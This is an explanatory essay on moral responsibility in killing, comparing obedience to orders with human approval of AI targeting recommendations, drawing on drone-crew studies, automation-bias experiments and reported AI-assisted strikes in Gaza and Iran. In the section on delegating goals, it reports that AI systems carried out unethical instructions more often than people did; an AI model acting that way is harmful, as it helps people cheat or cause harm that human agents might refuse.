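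The Vietnam survey has a similar weakness, because it asked men in the 1980s about a war that had ended in 1975. Other researchers checked the accounts of 260 of these veterans against military records and found little sign that they had made up their combat experience. This supports what the men said about where they had been and what they had faced, but military records can't confirm what a man was thinking when he fired.

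Later guilt is therefore good evidence of what someone believes now, but weaker evidence of what he believed when he killed. This is especially true if he is in therapy, because one aim of therapy is to change how he understands the killing.

### Does distance make killing easy?

Milgram's participants obeyed less when they could see or touch the learner. Drone crews can also find it hard to kill people they can see, even from thousands of miles away, because the camera brings them visually and emotionally close. Lee calls this the distance paradox. In *The Distance Paradox* (2019), he describes listening in on a Reaper crew's strike. After the missile left its rails, he realised that he had stopped breathing, and so had everyone else he could hear on his headset.

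Killing could be easy to do or easy to live with afterwards, and most of the research concerns how people live with it. The table gives rates from four studies of American crews. The first two come from *Drone Personnel* (2017), the third comes from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), and the fourth is the 2019 survey.

| Who | What the researchers measured | Result |
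|---|---|---|
| 709 drone pilots, 2003–2011 | Any recorded mental health diagnosis or counselling | 1 in 12, with no significant difference from pilots of manned aircraft |
| 670 drone pilots and 751 pilots of manned aircraft | High risk of PTSD, by questionnaire | 5% against 1% |
| 1,084 drone operators | PTSD symptom criteria, by anonymous questionnaire | 4.3% |
| 715 drone personnel who had watched a traumatic event | PTSD symptom criteria, by questionnaire | 6.15% |

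Chappelle and colleagues' 4.3% is lower than the 10% to 18% they cite for troops returning from deployment. But it is well above the rate in medical records, where fewer than 1% of drone operators have a PTSD diagnosis. Some operators presumably admit symptoms in an anonymous survey that they would not mention to a military doctor. But only 49% of those invited answered, and nobody knows whether the rest were in better or worse health.

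Other studies of drone operators' mental health vary in their findings. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) tested 41 Israeli operators, whose average depression and anxiety scores were below the cut-offs for a diagnosis. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, claims that drone operators develop PTSD about as often as some combat troops, and cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army operators. Most of the American surveys suggest a lower rate than in ground troops. Their results also reflect ordinary strain, since people who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD.

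Campo asked more directly about killing. Nearly three-quarters of his interviewees reported an emotional response to their first strike, though only about a third reported a negative one. Nearly a quarter had positive and negative feelings about the same event, often relief at having helped troops on the ground and regret at taking a life. All the interviewees rejected the comparison with a video game, but they had an incentive to do so, because they knew the public image of their work and were speaking to a fellow officer.

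In his full study of 111 aircrew, Campo found that neither watching a target for a long time nor having sharper video made an appreciable difference to their reactions. This counts against the idea that killing is hard to bear because the crew have got to know the victim. The strongest reactions followed missions in which friendly troops were in danger or the strike harmed, or nearly harmed, bystanders. In separate interviews with 74 American crew members, those who had witnessed civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to report negative reactions as those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Familiarity with the target was not reliably linked with negative reactions.

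Campo's evidence on whether killing is easy to do is more limited. About 4% of his interviewees, or four or five people, had taken steps to avoid killing, and half of those hid it from their superiors. Another 22 described holding back from strikes because something did not feel right, and each believed he had prevented unintended casualties. These 22 were a substantial share of the group, and their accounts show that distance did not stop them questioning instructions. But everyone in the study had killed at least once, so it could not include people who refused from the start.

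### Bandura and Lee on drone crews

In *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (*The Psychologist*, 2017), Bandura applies his theory to drone pilots. He argues that they switch their moral control off for a shift and on again when they go home, and that this daily switching is itself a strain. He accepts that many suffer. They had a moral justification for killing combatants, he writes, so it did not distress them, but close-up video of dead women and children haunted them.

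Lee replied that distress among crews is a sign of moral engagement. British crews had worked for years under an instruction to cause no civilian casualties. They had refused shots because of it, and sometimes had to watch friendly soldiers under fire without being able to help. Lee also argued that some moral comparisons with an enemy are legitimate, and defended a sensor operator who called Islamic State fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of what they did to gay men and Yazidi women.

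In *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017), Bandura answered that soldiers can be morally engaged in a mission and disengaged from the killing it requires. He classified the sensor operator's remark as dehumanisation.

Bandura's distinction is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test on drone crews. The theory can explain a pilot's lack of feeling after a strike as disengagement, and his suffering as failed disengagement or the strain of switching. The sensor operator's reason was that his enemies had committed terrible crimes. He was treating them as responsible human beings, so calling his reason dehumanisation assumes what Bandura needs to show.

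Lee's argument also has a gap, because distress after a strike does not prove that the person was morally engaged during it. The crewman who broke down two weeks later may have concentrated on the technical task and kept every other thought away until he got home. Lee's observation of a crew holding its breath is better evidence because it describes their behavior during the strike, but a crew afraid of missing would also hold its breath.

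### What later guilt says about the theories

If a man condemns a killing he committed by a standard he already held, then he kept that standard throughout. This fits Bandura's theory of moral disengagement better than Fiske and Rai's claim that violent people mostly think they are doing right. Someone firmly convinced that his victim deserved to die would have no reason to reproach himself unless he changed his mind about the victim. Meadlo's case doesn't fit either theory neatly. He said he thought at the time that he was doing right, as Fiske and Rai would predict, but the feeling lasted less than a day, which is very quick for a change of conviction.

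People can also feel guilty about a killing that did not violate their own standards. Several of Campo's interviewees regretted taking a life but said they would do it again if their job required it. One said he did not feel guilty but would prefer not to kill. Such regret shows that killing still mattered to them, but it does not show that they had ever suspended their moral judgement.

The people who feel no guilt are much harder to learn about. Burkman's trial accepted only veterans with PTSD who were distressed by killing or felt responsible for a death, and the study of atrocities drew on men who had sought help. Someone who killed prisoners and feels no guilt has little reason to visit a clinic, and he may avoid researchers if he fears prosecution. Investigators questioned the former policemen of Battalion 101 whether or not they felt troubled, so their detachment about the deportations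 to Treblinka offers some evidence about such people.

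## Is approving a machine's recommendation like obeying an order?

The British Reaper crews whom Peter Lee interviewed have the right to refuse to fire. A person who works with a *decision-support system*, which is software that recommends a judgement or an action, has a similar right to accept or reject the recommendation. Anyone who must approve, monitor or stop an automated system is its *human supervisor*.

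A supervisor who approves a bad recommendation can blame the computer afterwards, much as Calley blamed Medina. If approving a recommendation is like obeying an order, research on obedience can help predict how supervisors will behave. But the two differ in several ways, and most experiments on the question are recent and small.

### What separates a recommendation from an order

A soldier who refuses a lawful order can go to prison. A recommendation carries no such threat and creates no duty to comply. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, only someone with a legal obligation to obey can plead superior orders. If a supervisor approves a strike on a family because the software marked their house as an enemy post, he can't plead that he was ordered to do it, only that he was mistaken about the facts. A court could then ask why he believed the software.

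Commanders can make approving a machine's recommendation more like obeying an order. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, point out that standing procedures may require troops to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A supervisor under such procedures is obeying his commander when he approves a target, even if nobody has given an order about that target.

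Refusing a machine should also be less awkward than refusing a person. Few of Milgram's participants obeyed fully when they could stop without a confrontation, and a supervisor can reject a recommendation on a screen without offending anyone, unless his superiors are waiting for him to approve it.

The mistakes usually differ too, because a supervisor who approves a wrong recommendation often doesn't know that it is wrong. He is more like the ground commander at Uruzgan than like Meadlo.

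Like an order, a machine's recommendation gives a person something else to hold responsible. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, uses the term *moral buffer* for the distance that a computer can put between people and the consequences of their decisions. That distance makes it easier for them to hold the computer responsible for an act they approved. In Bandura's terms, this is displacement of responsibility. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre raises the worry that the more soldiers can blame their technical aids when something goes wrong, the less care they will take to prevent it. It also describes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern about *moral deskilling*, in which people who leave hard choices to a machine gradually lose the ability to make them.

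Blaming a computer differs from blaming an officer because a computer can't stand trial, as Medina could for the orders Calley attributed to him. Nobody may therefore be held responsible, or the supervisor may be blamed after all. *Who is controlling whom* warns that people who keep the final decision risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

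*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error of rejecting output that is accurate enough to rely on. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

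Making a machine more accurate doesn't remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who have never seen a system fail presumably have less reason to check it.

Both terms concern whether people's trust matches the machine's accuracy, not their conscience. A supervisor who wrongly trusts a machine's recommendation can approve a terrible mistake and still feel fully responsible for it, so evidence of automation bias is not in itself evidence of a moral buffer.

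### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people will follow a machine whose advice is worthless. In each of the 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians and how confident they were.

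A robot then gave a random answer, so it disagreed with the participant half the time. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In the robot's introduction, participants were told that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
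|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, hardly anyone changed their answer. The reversals in the table went in both directions, so in some cases people spared a target they had first taken for an enemy. In both experiments, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

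Social pressure explains little of why people defer to machines. In the laboratory, a life-size robot had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that only displayed text. Milgram's participants, by contrast, obeyed far less when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

People seem to have followed the robot because they thought it was better at the task. Online participants gave it an average of 3.78 out of 5 for ability and gave themselves 2.85, and those who rated it higher relative to themselves switched more often. Switching makes sense if this belief is correct. Suppose the person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the probability that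 the machine is right is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

This probability is more than a half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Someone who is right 60% of the time and thinks the machine is right 80% of the time should switch to the machine's answer when they disagree, because he would expect it to be right in 73% of those cases. If the machine answers at random, the formula reduces to 1 − *p*, so people who are right 72% of the time would be correct to switch in only 28% of disagreements.

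The participants' mistake was therefore to assume, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task, which is different from obedience. Milgram's participants could press the switch while thinking the experimenter was wrong to continue, whereas most people who followed the robot had apparently decided that its answer was the better guess. Even so, people in the laboratory who changed their answer were only about 48% confident in the new one, almost the same as in their old one.

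Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task bears no resemblance to real military targeting, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Participants also had nothing to check except their fading memory of an image they had seen for two-thirds of a second.

### When people can check for themselves

Participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment could check the recommendations they received. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. In 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in the 2022 group was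 aged 25 or under and had some university education.

In the easier rounds, where all the features were at least partly visible, the AI's wrong advice led cadets to change their answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public to do so in 9.0%. The totals used to calculate these percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated, using a statistical model, rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so by this measure the cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias.

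The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and describes this as algorithm aversion. These figures are doubtful because the cadet analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give about 524 rounds in total, close to the 516 analyzed. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

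The researchers think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they can't prove it. In their model, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would make an error. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), but a difference remained after the model adjusted for that. The two surveys were three years apart, and many people gained experience of AI in that time. The cadets did pay attention to evidence about the adviser's quality, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing but in only 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

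These rates are far below those in Holbrook's experiments, even among the public. The comparison is rough because Holbrook counted only disagreements. Still, Holbrook's participants were also warned that the machine might be wrong, and being able to look at the evidence again probably protects people better than such a warning.

Some trainee officers seem to have ignored the AI altogether in experiments that a university team ran in 2024. The Australian Army published the experiments in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The trainees controlled a remote weapon on a screen to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one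 or none.

Among 54 trainees who watched clear footage, the labels had no significant effect. The team thought the weapons might have been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 trainees. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but again the labels made no significant difference. The team concluded that some of the ethical alarm about this kind of AI is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.

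The trainees' independence from the AI did not make them accurate. In the clear footage, they had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32% when the object was an unusually shaped camera. They shot the person with the camera about two times in three, and a correct label did not measurably reduce this error. The paper describes them as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

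The experiment could also have missed a sizeable effect. In one set of blurred clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with none, and even this gap was not statistically significant. The results also may not apply to a system that recommends an attack, because a label only names what is on the screen and the trainee still has to decide what to do about it.

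### Advice about right and wrong

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact, whereas obedience research mostly studies people who know the facts and do something they may think is wrong. A few experiments have tested whether a machine can influence that kind of decision.

Adriana Salatino of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels developed a task to study this with Emilie Caspar and two other colleagues. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, in which 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators watching a radar grid. Five allies died if a cadet left an enemy alone, but attacking him could kill allies nearby. The cadets worked without help, with processed information, or with a recommendation.

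*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a later version of the experiment, in which cadets weighed an attack against the risk of collateral damage without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. The AI's input influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases. Officers in training can therefore be swayed even when they know what is at stake, although the experiment didn't compare the AI's influence with that of a human adviser.

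In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared robot and human assistants in a study of 62 American cadets. For three months, 41 cadets worked in a simulated command centre with a talking robot, and the other 21 worked with a human assistant in the same role. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which sparing all the soldiers would kill four million civilians, and sparing all the civilians would kill six million soldiers. There were also three compromises between these options.

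The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect (49% and 48% of cadets changed their answers). The adviser next recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About a third of the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start.

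Many cadets questioned the robot's right to give moral advice. One wrote that it was "a computer program and does not know moral correctness", and another did not "trust the morals of a computer". No cadet doubted that the human adviser was capable of moral reasoning. Explanations such as "just following orders" never made up more than 8% of responses. Tossell and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice changed how cadets weighed the two sides rather than simply making them obey.

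Some cadets rejected the advice and explained why, so scepticism did affect some decisions. Yet as many cadets changed their answers after the robot's advice as after the human's. With groups this small, the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that answered the question twice without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answers because the advice, whoever gave it, drew their attention to the death totals. The rarity of "following orders" as an explanation is also weak evidence, because defendants use that excuse when they face punishment, and these cadets had nothing to excuse.

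Studies of civilians also find that people can distrust a machine's moral judgment and still be swayed by its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but chatbot-style AI models persuaded them just as much about everyday dilemmas. Wolff's University of Regensburg dissertation also found that AI and human advice had comparable influence. But Wolff's participants mostly responded to advice to follow a moral rule. Advice to sacrifice some people for the greater good had little effect on them, whereas it swayed about half of Tossell's cadets, at least for a few minutes.

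### How much responsibility does a recommendation take away?

Cadets in the Belgian experiment said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI, aggressive or cautious. But their sense of agency, which the team measured by time estimates, rose in the morally difficult cases. The two measures had also diverged in Caspar's earlier research on commanders. Because the rise was linked to the difficulty of the case, it doesn't prove that working with AI strengthened the cadets' sense of agency. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, sense of agency, measured the same way, fell as automation increased.

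Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up with 36 Belgian cadets and officers, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, a small but statistically reliable difference (*p* = 0.002). The table converts these ratings to percentages and compares them with ratings from Caspar's shock experiments.

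| What the person did | Experiment | Own responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely | Caspar and colleagues, 2016 | 87% |
| Followed an order | Caspar and colleagues, 2016 | 35% |
| Passed on an order | Caspar and colleagues, 2022 | 56% |
| Decided about an attack alone | Salatino and colleagues | 88% |
| Decided about an attack with AI advice | Salatino and colleagues | 85% |

An order reduced the rating by 52 points, and AI advice reduced it by three. The exact ratio means little because the experiments used different participants, scales and tasks, and involved real shocks but not real attacks. Still, the gap is so large that approving a recommendation does not seem to *feel* much like obeying an order. The supervisors continued to regard the decision as mostly their own.

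Working with a machine can even make people feel more responsible, depending on the comparison. In the second part of Caspar's 2022 study, commanders felt more responsible when a robot carried out their order than when a person did. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about another experiment with cadets and officers playing drone operators, reports that participants felt less responsible when working with AI but appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when its recommendation was wrong. Perhaps an obvious error reminds people that their job is to check the recommendation. If so, recommendations that look sound may pose the greatest risk to a supervisor's sense of responsibility.

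### Four seconds to decide

Supervisors often have little time, and might be more likely to accept whatever the machine recommends when hurried. The Belgian follow-up gave participants 15 seconds for some decisions and four for others. They felt slightly less responsible when they had four seconds (70.8 versus 73.3 on the 200-point scale), and the drop was clearer in the morally difficult cases.

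Participants' decisions changed less. They attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the difficult ones. The paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI on these rates. But an overall attack rate is a poor test of the AI's influence. If the AI recommended attacking in some cases and holding back in others, people could have followed it often without changing the overall rate.

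*Split-Second Decisions* comes closer to testing whether people follow bad advice, because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them. Time pressure did not add to this effect, although the researchers had expected it to. But Salatino and colleagues review earlier studies of luggage screening and managing unmanned vehicles in which hurried people missed more of a machine's errors. Time pressure may matter more when finding the error requires a careful search than when the error is obvious.

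The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* gives a reason to interpret all these simulated attacks cautiously. To choose the 15 difficult scenarios, the team asked five experienced officers whether they would attack, and the officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. The conference paper also used 15 difficult scenarios. If the scenarios were the same, its participants attacked three times as often as the experts. A mistaken attack in a simulation harms no one, which makes it easier to attack with or without an AI.

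### When only one action remains

A decision-support system can also narrow the choices it offers. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility by having 274 people supervise a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, six actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash.

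People with only one permitted action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had played less of a part in causing it and had understood the situation less well. Felt responsibility did not differ reliably among people with two, four and six permitted actions.

Someone with only one permitted action is in much the same position as a soldier under orders. He can refuse, but refusing won't save the drone, and people in this group rejected the action in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Their lower ratings of responsibility may be accurate, because a person with no useful alternative is less responsible for the result, and recognising this is not moral disengagement.

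It is also unclear whether participants shifted blame to the machine. According to the paper's summary, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. If the summary is right, participants gave up some responsibility without assigning more to the AI, so "displacement" is the wrong term.

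Nobody could have prevented the crash in the final emergency, yet people who had at least two actions to choose from still felt responsible for it. An organisation could therefore make supervisors feel responsible by offering them a choice that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such *pseudo-choices*, because a supervisor who has only these cannot prevent harm or reasonably be blamed for it.

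### Giving the machine a goal

People also give machines instructions, and in that role they are more like commanders than subordinates. Nils Köbis and his colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, using tasks in which people could cheat. People were less honest when they delegated the task to AI, according to a summary by Rahwan (2025), *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*.

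Participants' honesty depended heavily on how they instructed the machine. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that about half stayed honest when they chose the data the machine would learn from, but between 12% and 16% did when they only had to set it a general goal. A vague goal lets a person benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. The superiors Bandura described do much the same with their subordinates when they approve harm only indirectly.

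Rahwan reports that AI systems carried out unethical instructions more often than people did, and that their built-in safeguards were inadequate. A commander who hints at a crime may meet less resistance from software than from soldiers, who might refuse as Dursi did.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* looks more closely at responsibility. People deciding how much money to share with someone else could involve an AI, and those who did gave away significantly less. Those who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Generous people used it more than selfish people, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. These results fit the idea of a moral buffer better than any of the targeting experiments do, because people seem to have sought out the AI as a way to behave selfishly. But they chose whether to use it, so it may have attracted people who already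 wanted to keep more money.

None of these people were approving a recommendation. They started with a selfish aim and found a convenient way to pursue it, whereas a supervisor may have no wish to harm anyone. The results are more relevant to a commander who sets the goals of a targeting system than to the operator who checks its output.

### How far the comparison holds

People seem to displace responsibility when they approve a machine's recommendation, as they do when they obey an order, but much less. The two situations are more alike when the options have narrowed to one action, because the supervisor then has hardly more choice than a subordinate. Time pressure makes people feel slightly less responsible, but the evidence that it makes them accept immoral recommendations is poor.

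The moral buffer has not been shown to explain what supervisors do. In the Belgian experiments, AI advice lowered felt responsibility and also influenced decisions, but the results do not show that either effect caused the other. People may follow a recommendation because they think the machine knows more, and feel less responsible for the same reason. The behavior of Holbrook's participants fits this explanation well. Caspar's work on orders does not settle the question of cause either.

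These experiments also did not test for moral deskilling. The cadets in Tossell's study worked with their adviser for three months, but nobody measured their moral judgement beforehand. The other experiments were too short to show how years of approving recommendations might affect someone's judgement.

A direct test would present the same harmful act to one group of officers as a superior's order, to another as a human colleague's advice and to a third as a machine's recommendation, then compare how many refuse. None of these experiments did that. A fourth group, whose superior expects them to approve what the machine recommends, would also be useful, because a supervisor in a real headquarters may have to disappoint a commander to reject a computer's advice.

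## What has happened where people approve machine-made targets?

In the experiments with cadets, a wrong answer harmed nobody. Israeli and American officers have approved real strikes on targets that software helped to select, first in Gaza and then in Iran. The evidence about how they did so is much weaker than the experimental evidence, because it comes mostly from what unnamed officers and officials told reporters, and from what governments and companies said in reply. An American military inquiry might settle the most important case, the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. But the Pentagon had still not released the findings nine months later, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

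### Gaza: hurried reviewers or accepted errors?

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Israeli army has used decision-support systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender recommended people it rated as likely militants. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously about Lavender to the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure the person was a man. The officers also said the army began to rely on the system after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90% of them correct.

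The Israeli military denied this account. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one. It also said that its databases only helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The claim about seconds has since become almost common knowledge. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, states as fact in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each target. Kahn and her co-authors think the early reporting was probably wrong on this point. In a footnote citing later journalism, they suggest that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted, that is, its rules of engagement.

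Responsibility depends partly on whether reviewers were rushed or were following rules that told them to accept the names. Suppose a commander accepts a system that is right nine times in ten. A list of 1,000 names will include about 100 people who are not militants. More time should help if the mistakes get through because reviewers are rushed. It will change little if the rules tell reviewers to accept any name above a certain score, and in that case they are following a standing order rather than being misled by a computer.

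Both explanations could be true, since a commander who has already accepted a 10% error rate has little reason to require long reviews. A footnote is also weak evidence against six people who say they were there. But the officers were anonymous and chose to speak, so their accounts can't show how long a typical review took.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, doubts that people simply approve whatever a machine recommends. He points out that scholars often assume, without evidence from the field, that officers will defer to a machine. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, people were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from a decision-support system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

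Shereshevsky worries more about volume. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than the law allowed because they could not find or strike them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, and an AI system 50 in a day. A supervisor could then reject every unlawful target and still help to cause far more destruction than his predecessors did. Obedience research is of little use to this supervisor, because it concerns orders that somebody ought to refuse, and each of his approvals may be legal. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would have destroyed as much without the software.

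### How Maven sped up targeting in Iran

The American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House committee that Maven's engineers first wanted software to search large volumes of data and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. That worked, but analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and paste results into slides. So the engineers redesigned the analysts' work around the software, and Maven is now used from the detection of a possible target to a commander's decision.

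Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials told Bloomberg reporters that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The US and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

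A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. At that rate, a commander could not have studied each target closely himself and had to trust the people and software that had produced the list. Individual approvals could have taken longer than 86 seconds, because planners had prepared the first day's list in advance and several people could work on it at once.

Officials have consistently said that humans decide. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. Retired General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports the chain of decisions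 or controls it.

Nothing reported from Iran contradicts these statements, but they leave out the part of the process that matters most for a supervisor's state of mind. Even when a person makes every final decision, software can determine which places that person considers, in what order, and with what evidence.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. Other counts differ. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died.

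The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the building and noted them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. Congress's auditors had already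 found in 2020 that it could not meet current needs.

Checks that might have caught the error before the strike were optional. Under military doctrine, a commander can order "target vetting", in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. One former intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a war. The newspaper reports that Centcom did vet targets in advance, which makes it harder to understand how a playground went unnoticed.

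Specialists in preventing civilian harm had also begun to review targets routinely, though no rule required it. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of the specialists looked at the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a specialist review would have raised the alarm.

The failure at Minab resembles the one at Uruzgan in 2010, where video analysts had information that never reached the ground commander. Both times, somebody recorded the crucial fact in a system that the decision-maker did not use. People had less than three hours to pass on the information at Uruzgan, but almost seven years at Minab.

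### Did AI play a part?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Bloomberg reporters that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These functions have already caught some anomalies.

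| Claim | Who makes it | Reply or limit |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Unnamed US officials, UN investigators | The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame |
| The targeting database wrongly listed a naval facility | Unnamed US officials | The Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the error |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed US officials | Palantir says nothing shows its software was at fault |
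| AI chose the school without a human decision | No official or investigator cited here | Hegseth and Cooper say that humans decide |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction, noting that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The officials describe a human mistake about a machine. It fits one form of automation bias, in which people do nothing because no alarm has sounded, except that Maven apparently had no such alarm.

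A targeting staff without AI could have made the same error. The false entry was in the database before Maven processed it, and people working at normal speed had repeatedly missed it. In 2021, American forces killed ten civilians in Kabul after misidentifying their target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors.

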